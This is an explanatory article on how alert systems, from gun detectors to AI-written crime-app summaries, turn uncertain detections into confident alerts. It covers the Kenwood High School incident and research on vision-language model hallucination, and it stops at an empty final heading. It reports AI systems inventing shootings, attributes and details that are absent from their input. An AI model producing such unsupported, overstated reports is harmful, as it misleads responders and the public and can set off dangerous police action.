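# How AI systems turn uncertain detections into confident alerts

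## How does a sensor reading become an alert that someone acts on?

Automated alert systems monitor cameras, microphones and other sensors for events such as a visible gun, a break-in or a fall, and notify someone when software detects one. Schools, alarm companies, care providers and homeowners use them because nobody can watch all the footage. For example, The Baltimore Banner, citing a state inspector general's findings, reported that the public schools of Baltimore County, Maryland, run Omnilert's gun-detection software on 9,500 cameras.

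The software at the core of such a system outputs a label and a number. The responder (the guard, dispatcher, police officer, medic or resident who has to act) usually gets a sentence of alert text. Most of the steps in between discard information, though writing the text can also add some. In an invented example, a camera over a school car park films a person with something dark in one hand at 18:42, in poor light.

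### From the scene to a score

A camera records a grid of pixels from one angle and misses everything outside the frame. An object in a distant person's hand may cover only a few dozen pixels. Some systems also shorten the recording before any analysis. *Asking a Multimodal LLM Whether Someone Fell* (2026) describes a home monitor with a microphone and a thermal camera of 160 by 120 pixels. When a simple trigger detects sound and movement, the system cuts a clip that starts 3 seconds earlier and normally ends 15 seconds later. The AI model that judges whether someone fell gets that clip but no information about what the person was doing a minute before.

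The next step is a classifier, a program trained on labelled examples to sort its input into fixed categories. The detector in *On-Device Generative AI for GDPR-Compliant Visual Monitoring* (2026), a prototype that writes alerts on a local device, has 80 categories, and an object outside them cannot appear in an alert. Suppose the car-park classifier has "handgun" on its list. It outputs "person" and "handgun", a position in the frame for each, and a detection score of 0.62 for the handgun. If the object also looked a lot like a phone, the output doesn't include that. Some products use more than one frame. Omnilert says its software compares several in sequence and checks the object's position relative to the hand, arm and body.

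A score of 0.62 corresponds to a 62% chance that the person has a gun only if the classifier is calibrated, meaning that about 62% of the detections it scores near 0.62 really are handguns. Many classifiers are not calibrated, and even one that was calibrated on test images can become miscalibrated in a place where guns are much rarer than they were in those images.

### The threshold and the base rate

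The system then compares the score with a threshold, say 0.60, and sends an alert if the score is higher. Detections scoring 0.61 and 0.99 produce identical alerts unless the software includes the score. Lowering the threshold raises recall, the share of real events that trigger an alert, and usually lowers precision, the share of alerts that are true. Operators who fear a missed gun more than a false alarm have a reason to set the threshold low.

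Precision also depends on the base rate, which is how often the event occurs among everything the system looks at. No software setting controls this rate. In another invented example, cameras record 1,000,000 sightings of people over some months, and in 10 of them the person is carrying a visible gun. The detector has a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, so it wrongly flags one in every thousand sightings of people without a gun.

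- True alerts: 0.95 × 10 = 9.5
- False alerts: 0.001 × 999,990 ≈ 1,000
- Precision: 9.5 ÷ (9.5 + 1,000) ≈ 0.9%

More than 99 alerts in 100 are false, from a detector that is right about 99.9% of the people it checks. The general formula is

precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate)).

If half of the people in the footage carried guns, the same detector would reach a precision of 99.9%.

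A detector's precision on a test set is a poor guide to its precision in a school corridor, where weapons are rare. *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026) reports 94.3% precision and 90.2% recall for a weapon detector on 2,191 images it had not been trained on. Only 444 of those images had no weapon. If each of the other 1,747 had exactly one, the detector found about 1,576 weapons and made about 95 false detections, or roughly four per hundred images. At that rate, a million images of unarmed people would produce over 40,000 false detections. The full system adds a stricter second filter and requires several frames to agree, which should reduce that number a lot.

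Test sets of unusual events in video have a milder form of the same problem. *Cerberus* (Zheng, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports that abnormal frames make up 5.38% of one common test set and 4.45% of another, and it uses 1% as its own realistic setting. Guns in the invented example are a thousand times rarer than that.

### Three ways to write the text

The car-park detection has passed the threshold, and something has to turn it into words.

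The oldest method is a fixed template. A program inserts the label, place and time into a sentence that a person wrote in advance, producing an alert such as "Possible handgun, camera 14, 18:42." The program can't add other details about the scene. If the template's wording is too strong, every alert that uses it has the same problem, and the person who wrote it is at fault.

A second method passes the detector's output as text to a language model, which writes the message without receiving the image. What the model can report depends on what the designers include in that text. *A Hybrid Vision-Language Architecture for Automated Defect Reasoning and Report Generation* (2026), a system for factory inspection, includes each defect's label, its place in a three-by-three grid and a line such as "Confidence: 91.3%". Without the score, the model has no basis for wording a weak detection differently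 from a strong one. In the alert prototype of *On-Device Generative AI for GDPR-Compliant Visual Monitoring*, the instructions to the language model work in normal operation, but the model can occasionally add "plausible but unsupported details". Such details are easy to define in this kind of system, as anything in the message that is missing from the input, and the paper proposes checking the message against the input automatically.

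The third method gives the image or video itself to a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and responds in text. Google's *Gemini for Home* announcement contrasts older notices such as "person detected" with a new one reporting that a "USPS delivery driver is placing a package on the porch". The new text names an employer, an occupation and an action. The video may plainly show all three, but a reader of the alert can't know that without opening the clip, and this method provides no short list of inputs to check the sentence against. Errors can also make an event sound either more or less serious than it was. 9to5Google relayed a report from The Verge that Gemini had described a homeowner's shotgun as a "garden tool".

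Real products mix these methods, partly because vision-language models are slow. Zheng and colleagues measured 8.48 seconds for one to process ten frames, against 0.43 seconds for an ordinary detector. Their system runs a lightweight filter first and sends only the suspicious frames to the slower model. In an early test, such a filter kept more than 95% of the abnormal frames while discarding over half of the total. Home cameras can also mix methods within a single event. Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home camera features* describes a notification that first reads "Person seen" and later changes to "Person rides bike outside", so two people who check their phones a minute apart may read different reports. A vision-language model can also be restricted to filling in a fixed form, as in the fall monitor, which leaves much less room for invented details.

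### Two alerts for one detection

Here are two texts, both invented, for the car-park detection. The first keeps to the evidence:

> Possible handgun in a person's hand, east car park, camera 14, 18:42. Detection score 0.62. No one has reviewed the image.

The second overstates it:

> ACTIVE SHOOTER. Man in black hoodie, armed with a handgun, is looking for students in the east car park. Send officers immediately.

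Five different things have happened between them, and they call for different evidence.

| Change | In the first text | In the second text | What would justify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped hedge | "Possible handgun" | "armed with a handgun" | A clear view of the object |
| More serious category | An object in a hand | "ACTIVE SHOOTER" | Shots, or someone firing |
| Invented attribute | "a person" | "Man in black hoodie" | An image that shows the clothing and build |
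| Inferred intention | None | "looking for students" | Words or actions that reveal a purpose |
| Added urgency | None | "Send officers immediately" | Evidence of present danger, and a rule on when to send police |

An alert can add unsupported details without dropping the hedge, and the reverse can also happen. "A man in a black hoodie may be holding a gun" keeps the hedge but adds a hoodie, although the detector's output didn't mention clothing. Even if the man is wearing one, the detail was a lucky guess. A vision-language model that had the image as input could have reported the same hoodie with good reason. Whether a phrase is unsupported therefore depends on the information available when the text was written, as well as on the scene.

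OASIS's *Common Alerting Protocol Version 1.2*, a standard format for emergency messages, requires separate fields for certainty, severity and urgency, so a sender can mark an event as extremely dangerous but only possible. In the certainty field, "Likely" covers any probability above about 50%, so calibrated probabilities of 0.62 and 0.97 get the same word. Attributes and intentions have no such field. They go into the free-text description, where the format places no check on them. Some devices may display only the optional headline, which OASIS recommends keeping direct and short, at around 160 characters, so the responder may never see the certainty field even if the sender filled it in correctly.

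### Reviewer, dispatcher, officer

In many systems, a person then looks at the picture. This is the only step after the camera that adds new judgement, and it can stop a bad alert altogether. Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*, describes two rounds of review in Baltimore County. The vendor's staff review whatever passes the threshold, then school officials decide whether to involve police. The first round removed 96% of what the software had flagged. Of the alerts that went on to the schools between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1% required a call to police. If both figures describe the same period, fewer than one flag in 2,500 ended in such a call. Matthews points out that this isn't a false-positive rate, because some of the alerts showed replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. The figures do suggest that the invented calculation above is plausible.

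In Baltimore County, school safety staff either validate an alert or cancel it, so their choice doesn't show whether they were certain or only fairly sure. According to Baltimore County Public Schools (2025), other administrators also receive the alerts, for awareness only. A cancellation helps only if they all notice it.

In the United States, The Monitoring Association, a trade body, publishes a standard under which burglar alarm companies grade each intrusion from Level 0 (no call to police) to Level 4 (threat to life). In a 2024 draft revision, the *Alarm Validation Scoring (AVS) Standard*, every intrusion signal starts at Level 1 and moves up or down as data come in. Video analytics can put an alarm at Level 2 without an operator's review if they indicate a high probability that someone is there. If they detect a weapon held in a threatening way, that can count as confirmation for Level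 4.

The company then sends the level to the emergency call centre as a fixed message, followed by an operator's own words. The Monitoring Association's *Guideline for Alarm Validation Scoring (AVS-01) Integration Within Automated Secure Alarm Protocol* (2023) sets the wording. At Level 2, the dispatcher reads that there is "proof or a high probability" of people at the site, but not which of the two applies. The draft standard's sample wording for a phone call describes the same level as "confirmed Human Presence".

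The Level 4 wording also loses its hedge, and no AI model is involved in removing it. The guideline defines the level as "it appears there is threat to life", but the fixed message reads "PERSON(S) PRESENT AND THREAT TO LIFE", and a summary of the levels by The Monitoring Association uses "confirmed threat to life". The operator's added words can restore some of the doubt or remove more. One sample in the guideline reads "multiple people in video, one with a handgun", while the draft standard's phone script describes a person who "appears to have a firearm".

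A dispatcher can ask a neighbour who calls what they saw, and can question an alarm company because the message system lets both sides exchange text. A sensor that reports directly may not be able to answer questions. In *Non-interactive Emergency Calls*, Rosen, Schulzrinne and colleagues (2020) set out an internet standard for emergency messages from devices, and note that the senders are usually machines that cannot receive a call back. Their sample burglary alert gives the dispatcher "Likely" for certainty, "Moderate" for severity, two unexplained sensor readings and a location. They add that not all such alerts go straight to the call centre, because a sensor may malfunction or react to something other than a real emergency. Some may first pass through an intermediary, possibly under human supervision, that filters them and compares them with others.

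Much of the information left out as an alert is passed along is still stored somewhere. The draft alarm standard requires companies to keep records for at least 12 months. These must include enough detail to reconstruct the analysis, such as the software version, along with the clip itself, data about it or an operator's description. An investigator can consult these records, but the responding officer generally has only a short summary from the dispatcher, over the radio or on a screen. Baltimore County Public Schools recorded that the first officer to reach Kenwood High School in October 2025, where a student had been holding a bag of Doritos, was responding to "a report of a suspicious person with a weapon".

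## What has gone wrong when automated alerts reached police and the public?

The Kenwood student was Taki Allen, then 16, who was waiting with three friends for a ride home from football practice. Police handcuffed and searched him and found no weapon. The school district, journalists and the students' lawyers have published accounts of that evening, and a state inspector general investigated it, so the alert's path is known almost minute by minute. People supplied the firm wording that reached the police. In other cases, mostly involving crime apps for the public, software wrote the text and often sent it before anyone checked it.

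### Kenwood High School, 20 October 2025

Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives this timeline:

- **7:04 p.m.** Omnilert's alert goes out for review.
- **7:05 to 7:06 p.m.** Three officials, one of them from the county police department, review the alert and cancel it.
- **7:17 p.m.** The principal reports the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school. Because it is after school hours, the officer calls the local precinct.
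- **7:23 p.m.** The first police officer arrives.

The principal's call came about eleven minutes after a member of the police department had helped to cancel the alert.

*School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026) summarises the students' account of what followed. At least six police cars pulled up, and eight officers ran towards the group, several with guns drawn. They ordered all four boys onto their knees, handcuffed them, and searched them and their backpacks. When they found nothing, one officer remarked, "It's the Omnilert." Allen recalls asking himself "am I gonna die" (WCBM, *Students sue Baltimore Co. schools and AI company after bag of chips*, 2026).

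Body-camera footage shows the officers gathering around the picture from the alert. According to WMAR-2 News' *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert*, several concluded the object looked more like a bag than a weapon. It's unclear whether any of them had studied the picture before they drew their guns.

### The detector and its first reviewers

The detector made the first mistake. *Lawyers' Committee Files Lawsuit on Behalf of Black Students Detained and Searched* (Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, 2026) alleges that the system reported a 90% probability of a gun on campus. If that number was a detection score, the district's record gives some reason to doubt that it was calibrated. According to the inspector general, fewer than 1% of alerts required a call to police. That figure covers alerts with every score, so it can't show how often a 90% alert is right.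 But if most alerts had scores near 90% and the scores were calibrated, most would have shown real guns and police would have received far more calls.

According to The Baltimore Banner, the inspector general's investigators concluded that the software reacted to the movement of Allen's hand, "including its position and angle", and not just to the bag. They described an unidentified item that stuck out slightly beyond the fingers, near hip or pocket level. Matthews adds that the object's reflective properties played a part. This fits Omnilert's description of its software and means that many other objects, held the same way in the same light, might have set off the alert.

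Omnilert's monitoring staff then reviewed the image. A company spokesperson, Blake Mitchell, told The Baltimore Banner that it "closely resembled a gun being held", so the staff "verified and forwarded" it to the school system with a short video and the camera's location. Here "verified" meant that a reviewer thought the image deserved the school's attention, but someone outside the company could easily think the reviewer had confirmed a gun.

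Mitchell said even people who know the object isn't a gun mostly think it looks like one. Allen, who saw the picture that evening, said it looked like a bag of chips. Omnilert declined to share the image, citing its privacy policy, so outsiders can't judge whether its reviewers' mistake was reasonable.

### A cancellation that the principal missed

The school system's reviewers corrected the error within two minutes, but the correction did not reach one of the people who needed it.

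Fifteen people had received the notification, five in the school system and ten in the police department. The principal opened it as a text message, followed the link to the video, and paused it to enlarge the picture. The cancellation came as another text message, and the investigators found that someone zooming in on the student's hand on a phone could overlook it. The principal reported noticing the cancellation only after watching the video, trying to contact safety staff, and speaking with police, who by then had cleared the school grounds.

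The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert* summarises the complaint, which alleges that the principal sent the resource officer a screenshot of the original alert and that the officer forwarded it to the county police. If so, the screenshot made things worse. An app can mark a live alert as cancelled, but a screenshot does not change, so its recipients could not have learned from it that the school system had already dismissed the threat.

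Responsibilities were also unclear. A district spokesperson first said the principal had followed protocol, then clarified that administrators should work directly with central security staff. The district told investigators it had trained principals in person before switching the system on, but it provided no attendance logs, and the inspector general couldn't verify the claim.

Nearby Charles County uses the same product but sends its alerts only to the security team. "Principals are not security experts," the district's safety director, Jason Stoddard, told The Baltimore Banner. He said the district had had no false positives, but he also described contacting the parents of flagged students who turned out to be playing with toy weapons, so he evidently doesn't count those cases. His figure isn't comparable with Baltimore County's, though the case for sending alerts to fewer people doesn't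 depend on it.

### How "may have a weapon" became "with a weapon"

The published accounts preserve some of the wording along the way.

| Who | Wording or decision on record |
|---|---|
| Omnilert's monitoring staff | "what appeared to be a firearm" |
| School safety officials | Alert cancelled, no weapon |
| Principal, in a message to parents | Administrators received an alert that a person on campus may have a weapon |
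| The report that brought the first officer | "a suspicious person with a weapon" |

The last row shows two of the five changes from the car-park example, because it drops the hedge and adds the word "suspicious". That word is closest to an inferred intention, since it implies that the person was acting like someone with bad motives. But the district stresses that Omnilert's alerts are "based on objects, not individuals", and nothing in the published findings suggests that Allen's behaviour worried anyone. The wording became weaker in one respect, because "weapon" covers more than guns.

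People did all of this. The software supplied an image and, if the lawsuit is right, a percentage. None of the accounts mentions a language model. They also don't record what the principal, the resource officer and the precinct said to each other, so we can't tell which of them left out the uncertainty. The district's phrase may summarize a longer and more careful report.

Restoring the hedge would have given the police only limited help. They most needed to know that trained reviewers had looked at the picture and found no gun, and "possible weapon" would not have told them that. The department later said that its officers had responded "appropriately and proportionally based on the information provided at the time". That defence implies that the information was at fault, and experiments have tested how such wording affects officers.

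### The lawsuit and the replies to it

On 17 November 2026 the four students sued Omnilert, Baltimore County, its board of education, and individual school and police officials. They allege negligence, false arrest, false imprisonment and unreasonable search. They seek damages and a court order barring the county and its schools from using Omnilert's product, or anything comparable, until they have adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff.

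According to Matthews, the complaint cites the inspector general's investigation for the claim that more than 99% of the alerts in county schools were false positives. That claim overstates its source because it counts every alert that didn't require the police as an error.

Omnilert apologised to the students and their families and said that the incident "should not have happened". It defended the design of the system, which sends anything that could be a firearm to trained reviewers "because missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome". It also said that school staff had cancelled the alert in about two minutes and that everyone who received it was notified. The principal's account is compatible with that, but a notification has no effect if the recipient overlooks it. In the statement, as WCBM reports it, Omnilert credited the school's reviewers with catching the error but did not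 mention that its own reviewers had let it through.

Omnilert's concern about missed guns is justified. In May 2026 a student injured in a January 2025 shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville sued the company, alleging that its software was running but failed to identify the attacker's handgun before the first shots. The attack killed a 16-year-old girl, Josselin Corea Escalante. Omnilert now faces one lawsuit over a false alert and another over an alleged failure to detect a gun, and moving its detection threshold to reduce one of these risks would increase the other.

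Baltimore County Public Schools declined to comment on the pending case. Soon after the incident, its superintendent, Myriam Rogers, said the program "did what it was supposed to do", since it had raised an alert for people to check. The district later agreed to adopt the inspector general's recommendations, which included reviewing how many people receive alerts and having staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages. It said it had retrained all administrators and its police partners in November 2025.

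Race is also in dispute. The inspector general found no bias in the software, which doesn't use race or gender. Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, still believes race played a part, and asked whether the principal would have alerted the authorities if the students had been white. The finding about the software doesn't resolve that question, because a person decided to call.

In *Gun-Toting Police Swarm, Handcuff Young Black Man After AI Mistakes Doritos Bag* (2025), Jay Stanley, a policy analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union, also blames "the human beings and institutions" behind the system, including the vendor, the school and the police. He lists the tendency to give computer alerts too much credence as one of several reasons why such an incident was predictable. The timeline only partly supports him, because the three officials responsible for checking the alert rejected it almost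 at once, and someone outside that group passed it on.

### Crime apps that write their own alerts

Crime apps monitor police and fire radio, convert the speech to text, and have an AI model write a summary, which goes to residents as a notification. CrimeRadar's App Store page, *CrimeRadar by TownTalk*, describes the product as using AI to "summarize and map potential incidents". Radio traffic is in one way weaker evidence than a camera image, because a dispatcher's first message usually repeats what a caller said, before anyone has reached the scene. Even an accurate summary of that message may be wrong about the event.

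404 Media's *Citizen Is Using AI to Generate Crime Alerts With No Human Review* relies on three sources who described how the Citizen app worked. The AI sent the initial notification without human review, and staff added context from later radio clips or removed private information after users had already received the alert. In one case, "motor vehicle accident" became "murder vehicle accident", probably because software transcribed the similar-sounding words incorrectly. The error put the event in a more serious category, and a human editor would very likely have caught such an odd phrase. Other alerts included names and license plates, which may have been accurate but harmed people's privacy.

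A CrimeRadar alert in Bend, Oregon, seems to have started with a similar error. An officer was at "Shop with a Cop", a charity event at which police take children shopping for toys. Tangermann's *AI Is Mangling Police Radio Chatter, Posting It Online as Ridiculous Misinformation* relays a report in which a police spokesperson, Sheila Miller, explained that the software transcribed the event's name as "shot with a cop". The app then suggested that someone had shot an officer on duty. Miller said this was especially frightening for police families.

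A real "man down alarm" also went off while the officer was at the event, according to the Athol Daily News, which cites the BBC. The Shib Daily's *AI Crime App CrimeRadar Sparks Panic With False Alerts, Company Issues Apology* says that the officer had activated it by accident. A listener who heard the alarm call and then "shot with a cop" might well have drawn the same conclusion. The recording is murky, but a person can make out the right words. The transcription got one consonant wrong, and the summary described a more serious event based on that error.

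A similar error occurred in Orange, Massachusetts, on 27 April 2026, after the police chief, James Sullivan, radioed for a car to go to the town hall and verify that a certain person was there. CrimeRadar's summary turned the person's name into "shooter at Town Hall", and the text spread on social media. A dispatcher in neighbouring Athol alerted that town's police chief, who phoned Sullivan to check. The error again probably came from the transcript, and it again made the category more serious, since the original message had described no crime.

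### Correct words, wrong event

Better transcription wouldn't fix every case. In Waco, Texas, an app reported that an officer had been injured in a shooting when police were holding a training exercise. A police spokesperson told KXXV (*Waco police warn residents about AI-generated crime alerts*) that the app had merged radio traffic from a back channel and the main one. Every word of the transcript may have been right, but the software combined two conversations, and the summary then reported a simulated event as real, leaving out the most important qualification, that it was practice.

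Fire & Safety Journal Americas' *AI-generated alerts in Colorado apps reported inaccurate fire and shooting incidents* (2026) describes several more cases, and KBIA's *AI crime app spreads false report of downtown shooting* describes one in Missouri. The errors in these cases entered at different points. The third and fourth columns below are inferences from the published accounts, because none of the companies has released a full trace of how its software produced the text.

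| Place and alert | What officials said | Where the error probably entered | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frederick, Colorado: firefighters battling a "commercial blaze" | Crews were simulating a building fire | Summary of exercise traffic as if it were real | More serious category |
| Longmont, Colorado: an apartment fire | The city had no reports of one, and the linked audio gave no location | Matching the audio to a place | Invented attribute |
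| Boulder, Colorado: a firefighter taken to hospital, condition not disclosed | No Boulder firefighter was injured that day | Transcript, then summary | More serious category and invented attribute |
| Columbia, Missouri: a teenager shot downtown | The app cited dispatches from three counties, none in the city's jurisdiction | Matching the audio to a place | Invented attribute |

The Boulder alert said that the firefighter's condition "was not disclosed", which implies that there was a patient and that someone withheld information. Reporters use the phrase after asking a hospital or a fire department. The alert used this news language to fill a gap in its information. Jamie Barker, a spokesperson for the fire service, said that the software had heard the information incorrectly, summarised it incorrectly and then "made an assumption".

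The Columbia alert also mentioned a "Genevieve County". Missouri has a Ste. Genevieve County, but no Genevieve County. Because the alert named its sources, a reader who knew the state could have spotted the problem, but most invented details give no such clue.

Nextdoor, a social network for neighbourhoods, gets its alerts from Samdesk, an AI-powered service. In autumn 2025, one of these alerts reported an active shooter at a federal facility in Boulder. A police spokesperson, Dionne Waugh, said that the AI had taken the information from an old online post. The mistake was in the choice of source, before the alert was written, and it mainly added urgency, because readers thought the danger was current. Residents phoned the dispatch centre about it. A dispatch supervisor in Greenfield, Massachusetts, told the Athol Daily News that calls to check an app's reports can keep staff from emergency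 calls.

### How the app companies responded

CrimeRadar says it keeps improving its system, verifies addresses automatically and puts posts through additional AI screening. A person reviews particularly sensitive incidents, such as those involving children. In the Orange case, however, its spokesperson said the report hadn't met the app's "escalation criteria for high-stakes incidents". A text about a shooter in a public building seems to be what such criteria are for, so either they're too narrow or the software failed to apply them.

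Other safeguards work only after publication. Users can mark a summary as inaccurate, and enough negative feedback removes it. The false Orange report received no feedback through the app, although people were sharing it elsewhere.

The company also points to its disclaimer that the text is AI-generated from public dispatch audio and should be verified with official sources. According to Fire & Safety Journal Americas, the disclaimer appears above the summary when a user clicks into an alert. Someone who reads only the notification on a locked phone won't see it, much as the Kenwood principal didn't see the cancellation when looking at an enlarged picture. Readers also can't tell from a general warning which of two alerts is doubtful.

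Nextdoor said it regretted the concern false alerts had caused. Its review system has human oversight "as needed", and it has added verification for events such as mass shootings and wildfires. Local agencies can now flag or correct errors on a map of alerts. Both companies remove posts they find inaccurate. Waugh objected that removing a post leaves people not knowing whether the incident happened. A resident who saw the alert and later finds it gone can't tell a false report from a real emergency that has ended.

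The apps' error rate is unknown. Police departments have more reason to publicise false alerts than accurate ones, and the news reports don't include how many alerts the companies send. Some alerts are mostly accurate. CrimeRadar's summary of an incident at a Greenfield shop on 30 July 2026 matched the details the police chief gave, except that it put the time at 6:32 p.m. instead of 9:32. The three-hour error equals the difference between Pacific and Eastern time, so it may have come from a clock setting rather than from the model.

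### Home cameras and crash detection

Notifications from home cameras can be wrongly reassuring. Gemini described a homeowner's shotgun as a "garden tool". The vision-language model itself made this mistake, and it isn't one of the five changes, which all make an alert firmer, more detailed or more alarming. Labelling something as less serious than it is can matter just as much, because a resident who reads about a garden tool has no reason to open the video.

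A fixed template can overstate an event even when no language model is involved. Apple's Crash Detection, introduced with the iPhone 14 in 2022, calls the emergency number when the phone's sensors register what looks like a severe crash and the owner doesn't respond to a warning. It then plays a recorded message saying that the owner "was in a severe car crash" and isn't responding. In October 2022, Joanna Stern reported in The Wall Street Journal that phones had been making these calls from roller coasters. The detector had misclassified the forces of the ride as a collision, and the message stated the crash as fact, without a hedge such as "possible". The owner had not responded, but only because someone on a roller coaster is unlikely to notice a phone.

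No published account of these app, camera and phone errors describes armed officers going to a scene because of a sentence a model wrote. The closest case was Orange, where a false report of a shooter reached a neighbouring police force, but the chief phoned first.

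## Why do models describe things that are not in the image?

The model that called a homeowner's shotgun a "garden tool" at least had a shotgun in its input. Vision-language models also name objects that don't appear in the picture, and some will describe a picture that nobody sent them. Researchers use the word hallucination for any output that the input doesn't support. It covers several failures with different causes, as the car-park camera can illustrate:

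- The model adds an object to a clear image. The picture shows a man next to a car, and the alert gives him a backpack.
- The model picks one reading of an ambiguous image. The dark thing in the man's hand could be a phone or a gun, and the alert says "handgun".
- The model describes an image it never received. The clip fails to upload, and the alert still reports a man in a black hoodie.

All of these alerts would sound equally sure, but a better camera would help only with the object in the hand.

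### One token at a time

Before a language model can use a picture, a vision encoder divides it into small patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. A second component then translates those lists into the format the language model uses for text. *Seeing without Looking* (Lan, Walter and colleagues, 2026) describes this standard design.

The language model receives a single sequence, made up of the patches, the instruction (such as "Describe this scene") and any text it has already written. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word, adds one of the likeliest to the sequence and starts again. Each step uses

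P(next token | image patches, instruction, text so far).

The picture and the words therefore influence the same probability. Suppose the model has written "A man stands beside a car, holding". Sharp image patches around the hand can make one continuation much more likely than the rest. If the hand covers only a few dark pixels, the probabilities stay close to what they would be from the words alone. In an invented example, they might be 45% for "a phone", 25% for "a bag", 20% for "keys" and 10% for "a gun". The model will probably write "a phone", and the sentence won't show that 55% of the probability went to other objects. An instruction to "describe the armed man" could raise the probability of "a gun" even though the image is the same.

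Some detail may be lost even earlier, in the encoder. Lan and colleagues found that patches from different parts of a picture became more alike as they passed through it, until the last layers hardly distinguished between regions. They suggest this may be why models' answers depend so little on fine local detail.

### Objects that usually occur together

Early captioning models invented objects often enough that researchers needed a way to count them. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, proposed CHAIR, short for Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance. It has two versions:

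- CHAIRi = invented objects ÷ all objects mentioned
- CHAIRs = captions with at least one invented object ÷ all captions

A program uses a list of synonyms to match the words of each caption to 80 types of object. It then checks whether people labelled such an object in the photo or mentioned it in their own captions.

In one of the study's examples, a model wrote "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench" about a photo with no bench. The caption mentions a person, a phone and a bench, so its CHAIRi is 1/3. Another model wrote "A woman is talking on a cell phone", which mentions two objects, both correctly. Together, the two captions have a CHAIRi of 1/5, or 20%, and a CHAIRs of 1/2, or 50%.

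CIDEr, a common measure of how closely a caption matches human captions, gave a higher score to the caption with the invented bench (0.87) than to the accurate one (0.54). Training a model to raise its CIDEr score could therefore make its captions less accurate. For a model called TopDown, such training increased the share of captions with an invented object from 8.4% to 13.6%.

The models in the main test mentioned objects that weren't in the image in 7.4% to 17.7% of their captions. Furniture made up 20% to 50% of these invented objects. Almost every model invented dining tables most often, frequently after the word "sitting" or "top". Models also tended to add a sink to captions that mentioned a kitchen, and a laptop to captions of cat photos. When the test photos combined objects that had not occurred together in training, the TopDown model's error rate rose from 8.4% to 11.3%.

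To find out where the errors came from, the researchers trained one model to predict objects from the image alone and another to predict the next word from the preceding words alone. The captioning model described a photo of a meal as "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork", but there was no fork. The image-only model predicted a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table, while the text-only model's top prediction for the last word of the caption was "fork". Captioning models that invented more objects generally made errors more like those of the text-only model.

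One invention could also lead to another. When the researchers blocked a model from writing an invented word, the rest of its sentence changed 47.3% of the time. For example, a model that invented a cat could then invent a chair. Similarly, a model that wrongly writes "gun" in an alert may be more likely to continue with "aiming".

These models are much older than the ones in current products, but CHAIR is still in use. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) applies it to detailed descriptions of up to 512 tokens, which leave far more room for invented objects than a nine-word caption. CHAIR is a weak test for alerts, though, because its 80 object types include knives but no guns, and an invented knife counts the same as an invented bench. It also doesn't cover clothing, actions or intentions. A model that mentions nothing gets a perfect score, so researchers also have to report recall, the share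 of what is present that the description mentions.

### Taking the object out of the picture

Lan and colleagues tested whether newer models still answer from the surroundings. They asked seven open models, which anyone can download, questions from POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether a given object is in a photo. They chose questions where the right answer was "yes" and then altered the photo.

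| Change to the photo | How often the models still answered "yes" |
|---|---|
| None | 93% to 99% |
| Black out the object's own pixels | 67% to 94% |
| Black out a rectangle around the object | 44% to 84% |
| Replace the object with an unrelated one | 27% to 63% |

Some of these answers are worse than others. Blacking out only the object's pixels leaves its outline, and a black shape like a baseball glove is some evidence of a glove. A black rectangle could be hiding the object. Replacing the object removes both possibilities, so the right answer is plainly "no". LLaVA-1.5-7B, the oldest design in the group, still answered "yes" in 63% of these cases, compared with 27% to 35% for the three Qwen3 models.

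The models did use the pictures to some extent. Without any image, their accuracy on POPE fell from at least 94% to between 50% and 57%, where guessing gives 50%. The alterations also narrowed the gap between the probabilities of "yes" and "no", often without changing the model's answer. An alert that shows only the answer omits how narrow that gap was.

When "unknown" was then added as a third choice, most models hardly ever chose it, even with no image or with three quarters of the picture blacked out. The exceptions were Gemma-12B and Qwen3-32B, which chose it 78% and 81% of the time when random noise made up 75% of the image. They were also the two least accurate models under that noise, at 54% and 60%, so "unknown" was usually a sensible answer for them. Yet neither ever chose it when there was no image at all.

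### One reading of an ambiguous picture

A common way to measure a model's uncertainty assumes that if a picture supports two readings, the model will sometimes give one answer and sometimes the other. A program asks the model the same question several times, with some randomness in how the model chooses its words, and groups the answers by meaning. It then calculates their entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of answers in each group. Ten answers with the same meaning give an entropy of 0. If five are "phone", three are "bag" and two are "gun", the entropy is about 1.5 bits.

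Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Visual Semantic Entropy* why entropy, a measure of how much a model's repeated answers differ, can miss uncertainty about images. The randomness enters only when the language model chooses its words. The encoder converts the picture into the same numbers every time, and if those numbers strongly favour one reading, every answer will repeat it. In their example, the right answer is "bag", but the model repeatedly answers "pouch", so the low entropy wrongly suggests that it's certain. Ten answers of "handgun" from one frame likewise come from a single reading of that frame, so an alert system shouldn't treat them as ten independent pieces of evidence.

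The researchers tested this explanation on questions that a model had answered wrongly. They estimated how sharply the numbers for each image patch pointed to particular words, then compared the most and least definite cases. Repeated sampling revealed uncertainty only in the least definite cases, because in the most definite ones the wrong answers mostly agreed with each other.

Their remedy is to add a little random noise to the picture before each of ten further answers. With "pouch" and "bag", this produced both words and also "pocket". They then measure uncertainty as

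u = Σ wⱼ wₖ d(j, k), summed over all pairs of different meanings,

where wⱼ and wₖ are the shares of answers with each meaning and d is the distance between the meanings. A split between "pistol" and "handgun" adds little, but a split between "phone" and "handgun" adds a lot.

One test of the method measured how often a wrong answer got a higher uncertainty score than a right one, where 0.5 is no better than chance. On a set of misleading pictures called VILP, the method scored 0.650 with the model Qwen2.5-VL, against 0.535 for the next best method. With Gemma3 it led by only 0.665 to 0.660. Even the better scores would leave many wrong answers looking certain. VILP is also an imperfect stand-in for poor footage, because its pictures are hard mainly because the wording of the question points to the wrong answer, while a dark frame is hard because it has too little information. A dark frame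 may also already contain so much noise that adding more reveals little.

### Pictures that never arrived

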